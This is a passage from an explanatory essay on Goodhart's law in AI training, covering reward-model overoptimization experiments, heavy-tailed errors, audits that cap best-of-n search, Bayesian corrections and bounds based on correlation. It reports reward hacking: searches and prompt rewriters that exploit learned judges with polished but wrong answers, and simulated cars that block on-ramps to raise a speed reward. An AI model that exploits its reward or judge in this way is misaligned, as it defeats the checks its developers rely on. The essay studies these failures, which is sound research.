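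For such plans, the results about tails and extrapolation still apply, but to each verdict separately. If a harder search moves from the cured disease to the bricks, the outcome is worse on both verdicts. If it moves to the mirrors instead, the first verdict rises from 8 to 9 while the second falls from 8 to −3, and there may be no further fact about whether the search succeeded. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* concludes that researchers should learn to do without "True Values". Carlsmith thinks that people must, in the end, partly create the answer by choosing.

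A cautious developer could choose the option whose lowest verdict is highest, which in the table is the cured disease. This rule avoids outcomes that some reflective people would find terrible, but it excludes any improvement that even one plausible way of reflecting would reject. It works only if the model can estimate the separate verdicts, which is harder than estimating one.

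## What has happened when learned judges were optimized hard?

Measuring how optimization affects idealized approval would require knowing V for every answer, including the strange ones that a strong search finds. Nobody knows V, and for some outcomes it may have no single value. Experimenters therefore use a stand-in they can compute, usually a larger model's score or the correctness of an answer that a program can check. They optimize answers for an estimate that is easier to compute and record how the stand-in changes.

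### A large model in place of people

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the pattern for these experiments with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which tested how far one can optimize against a reward model before the real quality of the answers falls. Human raters would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the results.

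As optimization grew stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve,

d × (α − β × d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The divergence depends only on n. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand options and 10 for 60,000. The researchers settled on the formula when they had searched only up to a thousand options. They then searched up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well.

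The formula also determines how long the decline takes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the divergence. If a search does best with 100 options, its gain would return to zero at around 5 million. That is far more options than the experiment covered, so the figure only indicates how gradual the fitted decline is. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

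Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, though proxies of every size needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than guessing. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. That comparison involved only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

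In this set-up, the KL penalty ended the improvement earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same progress, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

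### How much data a harder search needs

The 2022 experiment produced no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, a simpler form of their limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min{K, ln M}

ln M reflects the limited number of answers that the comparisons cover, and K reflects the strength of the search. For large n, best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so even a perfect judge's gain, about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, grows only as √K. The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain, so a harder search stops helping when there are few comparisons, and more comparisons stop helping when K is capped at a small value.

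This suggests that K should grow in step with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since K is about ln n − 1, the number of options to search, n, should grow as a power of M. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit that depends on M and an achievable gain that depends on √M, so in their model the power lies between 1/2 and 1. To make good use of a thousand times as many options, a developer would need between a thousand and a million times as many comparisons. Even then the extra gain would be modest, because it grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

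Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and found the n that gave the highest average gold score. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peak gains across ten dataset sizes M, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern was similar for the larger proxies and for a method that approximates ideal KL-penalized training. It also held when noise changed about a third of the comparisons, though the fit was slightly worse.

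The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variance, compared with 99.2% for the square root, and for the smallest proxy that difference is not statistically significant. Over the range tested, √(ln M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. For the larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better when the comparisons were free of noise. With either curve, each tenfold increase in data adds at best about as much as the one before.

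The experiment also tested only part of the formula. Aouad and colleagues varied M but did not fit the predicted interaction between K and M. For each proxy, they chose the best n by consulting the gold model, which a developer cannot do. The formula describes the peak of each curve, so it does not predict how far the gain falls when a search goes past it.

### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

A very large search can lose all its gains if reward models make rare, enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of such errors in two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

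Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Chatbots do not write random tokens, so the Llama texts are better evidence.

A sample of 16,000 texts will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automatic search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one was very improbable under Llama. A version of Llama that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original, but its average score would be only about 0.026 higher. In catastrophic Goodhart, by contrast, a tiny divergence is enough for a huge gain in score. The search covered only a minute fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, however, so worse cases may exist.

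These tests measured the score U, but the theorems concern the error X. A light-tailed U does not prove that X is light-tailed, because V and X could both have heavy tails that cancel when added. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in practice, and it is impossible if V is bounded. For example, if V is a rating from 0 to 10, U and X never differ by more than 10, so they must have the same kind of tail.

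A more serious limitation is that light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of V. Real reward models probably violate this condition, according to Kwa and colleagues, and Starling's later results support this view.

### Wrong answers at the top

Gui and colleagues tested Starling and 12 other learned reward models on five kinds of task: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming, and following instructions precisely. A program could check every answer. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four chatbots. The researchers compared the four highest-scoring answers in each set of 32 with the average answer. The high-scoring answers were correct less often in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming.

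| Reward model | Rank accuracy in programming | Best n | Correct answers lost between best n and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |

A best n of 1 means that any selection did harm. With Starling, the top-scoring program out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. The first four losses in the table held up when Gui and colleagues checked them on separate data and corrected for the number of tests, but the last two did not.

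Most of these failures are poor examples of an estimate that works on ordinary cases and breaks down at the extreme. Four of the six models had a rank accuracy below the 0.5 that guessing would give. They judged programs badly in general, and an ordinary benchmark of programming answers would have shown this. Only Eurus showed a statistically reliable rise followed by a fall, and its peak came at just two options.

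The failures also depended on which chatbot had written the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but about 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models had similar reversals. So a reward model that passes a test on one chatbot's answers may fail on another's, even on the same task.

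The wrong programs that reached the top tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often came with documentation and explanatory prose, but less often included examples or checks. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores, but the pattern is what one would expect if a judge, like human raters, partly goes by appearance.

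Reward models did better on mathematics. In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues used 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. None of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given the question and answer in the usual format. But when one of them, Tulu-3 8B, received only the answer, formatted as a user's message, its results on the competition problems peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. When the researchers restored the usual format but replaced the question with a placeholder, there was no longer a clear decline. The unfamiliar format may therefore have mattered as much as the missing question.

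Searching more than 256 answers can reveal failures that smaller searches miss. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out. When scores are normally distributed, this combination eventually makes accuracy fall as the search grows. Accuracy did rise and then fall in some settings, particularly often with a reward model called RAMO. In others it leveled off or kept improving slowly.

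A Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters was the exception to the wider spread of incorrect scores. Gui and colleagues found that its results on competition mathematics were still improving at n = 256. The two studies agree, but only on this one model.

### Judges that work from written criteria

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge and give it written instructions, often a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria a good answer should meet. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model against such rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a set of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked which ones an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To see whether training had worked, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of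 the same model.

They first calculated how much errors at different ranks matter. Suppose true values and estimates are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, and training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.1. In the ideal trained model, the top tenth of answers by estimate receives about 63% of the total weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. Misjudging the worst answers therefore hardly matters, as long as the estimate keeps them near the bottom.

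The original rubrics were least useful for comparing the best answers. They picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers, but in only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two good answers often meet the same criteria, so the second figure does not show that the rubrics did worse than chance. Good answers may also be closer in quality, which would make any two judges disagree about them more often. The gap therefore does not prove that the rubrics were more biased at the top, but when a rubric cannot separate two good answers, training on its scores cannot favor the better one.

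The researchers improved the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 pairs of excellent answers from other models and having it add criteria that distinguished them. After several rounds, agreement on stronger pairs rose to between 48% and 49%. On health questions, training with the original rubrics had raised the model's win rate against Qwen3-8B from 10.8% to 21.7%, and training with the best refined rubrics raised it to 34.4%. On finance questions, refining the rubrics raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

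With much longer training, the models that used the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse quickly. Those that used the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer, but eventually declined too. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, a bias that affected both tasks would not show up in the win rates. But scores on two professional benchmarks with criteria curated by human experts followed a similar pattern, so the decline was not due only to how GPT-4.1 judged the results.

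An optimizer can also exploit a judge by changing a system's instructions without changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote instructions to get higher scores from a language-model judge. The program raised scores by imitating the judge's preferred wording, which was easier than doing the task more precisely. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one such rewrite raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Nothing in the record of rewrites had directed the program to this weakness.

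Making a judge more accurate can be difficult as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of adjustments to a judge of code quality, which the developers checked against expert ratings of 54 repositories. The judge's accuracy hit a ceiling that stricter definitions and rules about known defects did not raise. Accuracy improved further when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, which raised exact agreement with the experts by 9.3 points to 51.9%. That is only five more matches out of 54, so some of the improvement may be luck.

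Learned judges are especially vulnerable to optimization when they have no correct answer to consult. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play training against such judges and identifies conditions under which their verdicts become a corrupted training signal. It also cites earlier evidence that both people and preference models can favor a convincingly written answer over a correct one. If so, replacing the judge with ordinary human raters would not remove the problem, because they would have the same weakness.

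### One estimate under three optimizers

All these results come from particular combinations of an estimate and an optimizer. Wahi uses a small calculation to show why a result for one optimizer may not hold for another. The calculation compares two estimates on five made-up outputs, which have true values between 0 and 0.9 and an average of 0.31 before optimization. One estimate overrates two rare outputs, which together make up 4% of what the model produces. The other gives a score of 0.90 to the most common output, which makes up half of what the model produces and has a true value of 0.

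The calculation compares three ways of optimizing. Free reweighting, which stands in for training, can shift probability toward any output. Best-of-n selects from samples. Limited reweighting, a rough model of changing a prompt, can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The table gives the average true value at the strongest setting of each.

| Optimizer | Estimate that overrates rare outputs | Estimate that overrates a common output |
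|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Free reweighting | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited reweighting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first estimate, best-of-n raises the average true value to 0.68 at n = 8, but the average falls below its starting point at n = 87 and ends at 0.10, the value of the rarest output. Limited reweighting ends at 0.60 because it cannot put all the probability on that output. The estimate would therefore seem safe to someone who tested it only with limited reweighting, even though it would seem useless under best-of-4,096.

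The restriction does not protect against the second estimate. That estimate's worst error is on an output the model already produces half the time, so even a limited change can make that output dominant. Best-of-n does harm from the start, lowering the average to 0.18 at n = 2. Staying close to the original model is therefore safe only if the estimate has no large errors nearby.

Wahi's numbers are invented and involve no language model, so they are evidence of what can happen, but not of how often. The best evidence on real models is milder. In the 2022 experiment, the relation between proxy and gold scores was broadly similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, although their divergences differed greatly. It did not include changes to prompts.

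### What the stand-ins leave out

Let G be whatever stands in for the truth in an experiment. The error of the estimate is then

U − V = (U − G) + (G − V)

and all of these experiments measure only U − G. Suppose a proxy and a gold model both give 3 points too many to answers that sound certain. A search for high proxy scores will favor such answers, the gold score will rise, and the experiment will record an improvement that informed people would not recognize. Shared errors of this kind are likely when a proxy learns from the gold model's own verdicts. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and the proxies were also versions of the same family of language models. The real declines may therefore have been larger than the measured ones.

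The real declines may also have been smaller than the measured ones. A gold model is itself a learned estimate, and a heavily optimized answer can differ as much from its training data as from the proxy's. If the gold model gives low scores to unusual answers that people would like, part of the measured decline is an error in the gold model. Comparing gold scores with informed people's judgments of the most heavily optimized answers could settle this, but none of these experiments collected such judgments. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences among the next steps for their work.

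Checkable answers avoid the problem of a fallible gold model, because a program that passes a thorough set of tests does what the tests require. But correctness is only part of what people approve of. No test can determine whether a reply to a grieving person was kind, or whether a user who received flattering advice would still approve of it after hearing the other side. The sycophantic answers that raise A above V can't be checked this way either.

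A direct test would be practical for ordinary answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a very large number of ratings because they wanted to fit whole curves, but detecting a large decline takes far fewer. If judgments are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, about 64 careful judgments at each of two search strengths would detect a fall of 0.5 four times out of five. Each judge would need time to learn the relevant facts and think, but 128 judgments is a manageable number.

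Such a test would still concern ordinary text. The experiments so far have used answers to everyday requests, mathematics problems, short programs, and questions about health and finance. None of them involved a plan that would change how people live, where reflective people might disagree about V itself. Their searches were also weak compared with what a planner could do. The largest best-of-n search, which chose among 60,000 options, had a KL divergence of 10 from the original model. A planner that always finds a plan the original model would write once in 10²⁰ attempts has a divergence of about 46.

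## Is it enough to know how the estimate errs?

A developer who knows how a learned estimate's errors are distributed can choose options by a corrected estimate instead of the raw estimate U. The corrected estimate is the average V of all options with the same U. This Bayesian correction starts from a *prior*, a belief about how V is distributed before anyone has seen an estimate, and updates that belief based on the estimate.

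If the prior and the error distribution are both right, corrected estimates are accurate on average even for the option that scores highest, so the optimizer's curse disappears. A larger search also cannot lower the average V of the chosen option, because the chooser could always ignore the extra options. The *AISC team report*, written in 2023 by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, likewise limits this hopeful case to choosers whose beliefs about the true goal are well calibrated.

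The correction changes the choice when the noise is heavy-tailed, but not when it is normal and equal across options, because then every estimate shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example of good and bad options with Student-t errors (three degrees of freedom), an option's chance of being good peaks at 76%, when its estimate is about 2.3. A chooser who knows this takes an option with an estimate near 2.3, which is good about 76% of the time in any large search, compared with 52% for the option with the highest of 100,000 estimates.

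### A raffle with noisy prizes

Unequal noise also changes the choice. Suppose a raffle winner can pick either a book worth 10 or one of many widgets worth 1 each. The winner's estimates of these values have independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. With 50 widgets, the highest widget estimate averages 1 + 4 × 2.25 = 10, so the top widget looks as good as the book. With a thousand widgets, it averages about 14, and a winner who picks the prize with the highest estimate takes a widget more than 99% of the time.

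Now suppose the winner believes beforehand that prize values are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, and knows how noisy each judgment is. The corrected estimate is

3 + (score − 3) × 9 / (9 + noise variance)

The fraction is 0.9 for the book and 0.36 for a widget. The book's score of 10 therefore becomes 9.3, while a widget's score of 13 becomes 6.6, and the winner takes the book.

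A widget would need a score of 20.5 to match that book. With a million widgets, the top score averages about that much, so the correction raises the breaking point from 50 widgets to a million but doesn't remove it. This happens because the prior wrongly treats each widget's value as an independent draw from a wide range, and a million such draws would include some worth more than the book.

A careful winner could notice the mistake. If the prior were right, widget scores would average 3 with a standard deviation of 5. They actually average 1 with a standard deviation of 4, which is what noise alone would produce, so the winner can conclude that all the widgets are worth about the same and ignore their scores. In this way, ordinary data can correct a wrong belief about ordinary options.

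### Can uncertainty make an optimizer cautious?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that people can use what they know about a proxy's flaws to reduce or remove the effects of Goodhart's law without giving up on maximization. In his essay *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an AI agent has a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 things that people might care about. The agent knows that people care about five particular things and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. Investing x in something raises its level to the square root of x, so returns diminish.

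If the agent maximizes the average level of the five known things, it puts 200 into each, raising each to about 14, and neglects everything else. If it maximizes the expected average over all 105 things that matter, it raises each of the five to only about 8.2 and each of the others to about 0.8. This raises the average over all 105 from 0.67 to 1.17.

Armstrong also tells the agent that human value is fragile, meaning that the loss of a single important thing can ruin an outcome. To represent this, he has the agent maximize the *lowest* level among the 105 things instead of the average, and the agent then raises everything to a level of about 1. In his full version, some of the unknown things are 40 times harder to raise. When there are only a few of these, the agent bets that people don't care about them. When there are 40, the chance that none of them matters is only about 1%, so the agent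 raises all 1,005 things together. The agent is still a maximizer in all these cases, and only the description of its goal has changed.

But the agent started with the list of 1,005 things already drawn up. Armstrong acknowledges that drawing up such a list is a challenge, and that people might care about some variable without the agent knowing whether they want it high or low. If a model of approval leaves out an absent friend's side of a quarrel, hedging among the things it does represent won't protect that friend.

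*All I know is Goodhart*, a later essay by Armstrong, asks what an agent can do with almost no such knowledge. Suppose every possible pattern of errors is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which overestimates and underestimates trade places. The errors then cancel, the expected V of every plan equals its U, and the agent maximizes U as if it had no errors. People usually also know that pushing a proxy to its maximum turns out worse than leaving things alone. A factory that counts straight pieces of metal as nails will, under enough pressure, produce many pieces of metal and few nails. Nobody wants the mirror-image goal, which is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Ruling out such goals lowers the expected value of the plan that maximizes the proxy, so the agent may choose a different one.

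In *When Goodharting is optimal*, a third essay on the subject, Armstrong traces the fear of such outcomes to the same source, people's sense that they have left some key information out of the reward.

Commenters on *All I know is Goodhart* doubted that this one piece of knowledge would be enough. One pointed out that the knowledge concerns a single plan, and that the agent may move to a very different plan that scores nearly as well by exploiting another flaw. Another described someone who values x + 2y but has only ever seen x change, because y has always been 10. Starting from x = 2, where the value is 22, this person raises x to 10 and the value rises to 30. But x and y draw on a shared total of 20, so raising x further reduces y, and at x = 20, y is 0 and the value is only 20. Even someone who knows that exactly one factor is missing, and that the value and the limit are both linear,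 cannot tell when to stop raising x, because that depends on how much y matters and how large the shared total is.

### Who supplies the uncertainty?

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) replies to Armstrong and withdraws Demski's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart. Demski asks why a weighted average of many roughly right accounts of human values should be safe to optimize if optimizing one such account is dangerous. The average is also only roughly right, so at best it withstands more optimization before it fails.

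An agent can give the true account some weight and still act against it. Suppose a plan scores −10 under the true account, which has a weight of 40%, and 10 under all the wrong accounts, which share the other 60%. The plan's expected value is 2, so the agent prefers it to a plan that scores 0 under every account. In a first analysis, Demski finds that the true account needs a weight above one half to be sure of any influence. The usual case should be better, since plausible accounts fit the same human judgments and therefore overlap.

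Armstrong answered in the comments that this analysis assumes losses of ordinary size. If people's values fall steeply when something essential is lost, the plan might score −100 on the true account, and its expected value would be −34. This is a good answer when the agent knows which losses are steep. Armstrong also agreed that the true account must be among the candidates, and proposed defining human values by a process that guarantees this if the set of candidates is large enough. Demski suspected that people may not have a single true account, in which case the process would have nothing to include.

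Demski's other proposal is calibration, which requires that raising or lowering all the estimates at a given level would not improve them. A learner that has seen many things it estimated at 9 turn out to be worth 7 can correct the next 9. Demski thinks this deals with much of regressional Goodhart. It does little for extremal Goodhart, because a learner that has hardly ever seen an estimate of 20 has too little evidence to correct one.

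### What an ordinary test cannot see

Gui and colleagues measure this blind spot with the *calibration curve*, which plots average V against the rank of the estimate, from lowest to highest. Suppose two estimates have identical curves except among the top fraction δ of options. Under best-of-n, the average V of their winners can differ by at most

(range of V) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)

They call this the invisible-tails lemma. The second factor is the chance that at least one of n options falls in the top fraction δ. If none does, the winner comes from the part where the curves agree. The limits below are for a defect confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores.

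| Options searched | Largest possible effect, as a share of V's range |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

A developer who tests best-of-100 thoroughly could therefore miss a defect that makes best-of-10,000 fail. Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite sample can rule out failure in larger searches. For any number of options tested, some other calibration curve gives almost the same results up to that number but returns V to its baseline in larger searches. For example, even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually returns a bounded V to its baseline, but if only one option in a million has such an error, the results of best-of-1,000 change by at most 0.1% of V's range.

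A Bayesian chooser must fill this gap with its prior. Imagine two developers who each examine 10,000 random options and find none so overrated that it would win any search. Before the test, the first developer considered every rate of such defects equally likely. The second was 91% sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 (its prior probability that the rate was below p was p^0.01). After the test, the first developer gives about a 50% chance that another 10,000 options contain a defect, and the second gives 0.7%. Both have reasoned correctly from their priors, but the first will refuse to run a search of 10,000 options and the second will run it without much worry.

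Instead of judging random options, developers could draw a million options, score them all, and ask people to judge only the top 100, since scoring usually takes much less effort than careful human judgment. A search that picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 options would choose one from this top 1 in 10,000 about 63% of the time. Developers would therefore learn far more about that search from these 100 careful judgments than from 10,000 judgments of random options. But this method can't test plans that the original model would almost never write.

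### Auditing the top and capping the search

Gui and colleagues turned the idea into an audit. On half of the prompts, they compare the correctness of the top-scoring eighth of answers (four out of 32) with the average for all answers. If the top four do worse, the audit limits the search to the number of answers that worked best on that half, then tests the limit on the other half. Otherwise the search keeps all 32.

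If we know where an estimate errs, we can tell which searches the error affects. Best-of-n results can get worse as n grows only if the calibration curve turns downward somewhere, and a downturn at rank u most affects the value of adding one more option when n is about u/(1 − u). A downturn at the 75th percentile matters most at n = 3, and one at the 99th percentile matters most at n = 99.

Across all 65 combinations of reward model and task, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points over always taking the best of 32. In the six combinations, all in programming, whose top answers were worse than average, it raised the share by 9.2 points. In four of those six, the best cap was n = 1, which amounts to not using the reward model. A softer rule, which picks answers at random but favors higher ranks, also gained 9.2 points in those six.

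The audit was very good at predicting where a cap would help. Given one case where the cap reliably helped and one where it did not, it ranked the first as riskier 98% of the time. Ordinary rank accuracy did so 97% of the time, too close to tell from the data which is better. Rank accuracy did well because most of the reward models whose top-scored answers were bad also judged programs badly in general. The audit also requires answers that someone has checked for correctness, and a clean result at 32 options does not guarantee one at 33.

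### Can the scores alone reveal the danger?

Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores would let a developer detect a dangerous tail without checking any answers. The spread got the ranking right only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though the uncertainty range included 50%.

The theory explains the poor result. For an answer with score s, the odds of being correct are the baseline odds multiplied by

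(density of s among correct answers) / (density of s among incorrect answers)

The scores alone don't distinguish excellent answers from overrated ones. Suppose 95 answers score around 5 and five score around 15. Those five might be brilliant, or they might be flattering falsehoods, and the scores would be the same either way.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nonetheless uses only the scores to choose how cautious to be. Its method rescales each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimates how densely answers cluster near the top. The paper calls a crowded top heavy-tailed, a different use of the term from the one for unlimited errors. The method strongly favors high scores when the top is sparse, with weights close to e^(score/λ), and uses weights closer to proportional to the score when the top is crowded. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gets about 148 times the weight of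 one scoring 0.5 under the first rule, and twice the weight under the second.

Hsu and colleagues report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and tests of human preference. Their method can do better if crowding at the top tends to go with overrating in the cases tested. Gui and colleagues failed with a cruder measure, but that doesn't refute the method, which they did not test because their data lacked the scaling it needs. A developer still needs checked answers to find out whether crowding goes with overrating for a new estimate.

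### A floor from correlation

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes a more general form of caution, in which an agent knows how reliable its estimate is and limits its optimization accordingly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee of this kind that requires no knowledge of the error's tail. It uses only the correlation ρ between U and V under the original model, and a measure of how far the new model has moved, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This is the average of P/Q over the new model's outputs, minus 1, where P and Q are an output's new and original probabilities. With both gains in standard deviations under the original model,

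gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in U − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The proof splits the standardized estimate into ρ times the standardized V plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − ρ². The gain in U is ρ times the gain in V plus the gain in the remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new distribution can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting the largest possible gain in the remainder gives the bound, which holds for errors of any shape, including errors that depend on V.

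For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n. Here is how the guarantee compares with the actual gain under independent normal noise when ρ = 0.9 and the estimates are normally distributed.

| Options drawn | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
| 100 | −0.61 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | −7.2 | 2.92 |

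The floor is highest at n = 9 and drops below the baseline before n = 60. Someone who knows only the correlation can therefore justify a small search, but would also need to know the tail to justify a large one.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the bound to design a training penalty proportional to √χ². The original model's floor is exactly zero, so a model that maximizes the floor can't be worse than the original, though it may be no better. For single answers, a mild form of selection guarantees an improvement. It multiplies each option's probability by 1 + tz, where z is the option's estimate in standard deviations above the average. This raises the average V by exactly tρ standard deviations. The multiplier t must be small enough that no weight is negative. If the lowest estimate is 2 standard deviations below average, t can be at most 0.5, so with ρ = 0.9 the gain is at most 0.45 standard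 deviations.

In one experiment, self-driving cars in a traffic simulator were rewarded for average speed, while the true goal was to reduce commuting time. The two were correlated under typical driving. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely, and the measure of commuting time rose from 2.28 to 57.4 on the experiment's scale. With the χ² penalty it fell to 1.15, close to the 0.93 from training on the true goal. The penalty applied to the situations the cars reached as well as to their individual actions, which can matter a great deal over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time looked close to the original behavior but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

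The results for chatbots were less striking. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. By that measure, the original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Both penalized scores come from the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a developer could not see. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the larger reward model directly because they found that strong optimization could exploit it too.

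The theorem uses the correlation over everything the original model might produce, which a test can misestimate. Suppose an estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with V, except that it overrates one option in a million by 1,000 standard deviations. These rare errors double the variance of U and lower the true correlation to about 0.64, but a test of 10,000 options has only a 1% chance of including one. Clipping the scores to a fixed range solves this problem, because a rare error of limited size hardly affects a correlation. The limit on how far a planner can move from the original model is harder to avoid. For the planner that makes a one-in-10²⁰ plan certain, the χ² divergence is about 10²⁰, and the floor on V is billions of standard deviations below the baseline.

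## Is extreme divergence likely, or only possible?

Nobody can test an estimate on every option, so any forecast about strong optimization depends on assumptions about the untested options. It is fairly easy to show that some estimate would pass a developer's tests and still lead to disaster, but much harder to show that most of the estimates that pass would lead to disaster. Even that wouldn't settle whether the estimate a developer actually trains would.

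Extreme divergence could be possible without being likely. The air in a room could by chance gather in one half and suffocate everyone in the other, but almost none of its possible arrangements are like that. Counting possibilities can mislead, though, when some are more likely to be selected than others. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most strings in print are not, because people don't choose letters at random. Training doesn't produce estimates at random either, so we can't judge how likely extreme divergence is just by counting the possible estimates that diverge.

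### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers use the word "catastrophic" for very different outcomes, which adds to the confusion. Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that average V returns to the baseline while the estimate rises without limit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets a threshold between two reference points. The upper point is the best an agent can do with no information about its environment or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The lower point is roughly what happens when an extremely capable agent pursues a goal that someone chose without any such information. That agent might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants.

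In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call an estimate catastrophic if optimizing it without limit takes V to the lowest value of any outcome, regardless of the starting point or optimization method. They also define a partial version, in which V ends at or below a chosen level.

The table's last column uses a made-up scale on which the worst outcome is −1, the best is 1, an ordinary outcome is 0.6, and a world rearranged for an arbitrary goal is about 0.

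| Source | Where V ends up in a catastrophe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | At the baseline | 0.6 |
| Marklund and colleagues | Below a threshold between the arbitrary goal and the uninformed agent | Below 0.3 |
| Cross and colleagues | At the lowest value of any outcome | −1 |

Kwa and colleagues' definition of catastrophe can include performance that Marklund and colleagues call "useless but benign." A proof about one kind of catastrophe may not apply to the others.

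### One wrong number

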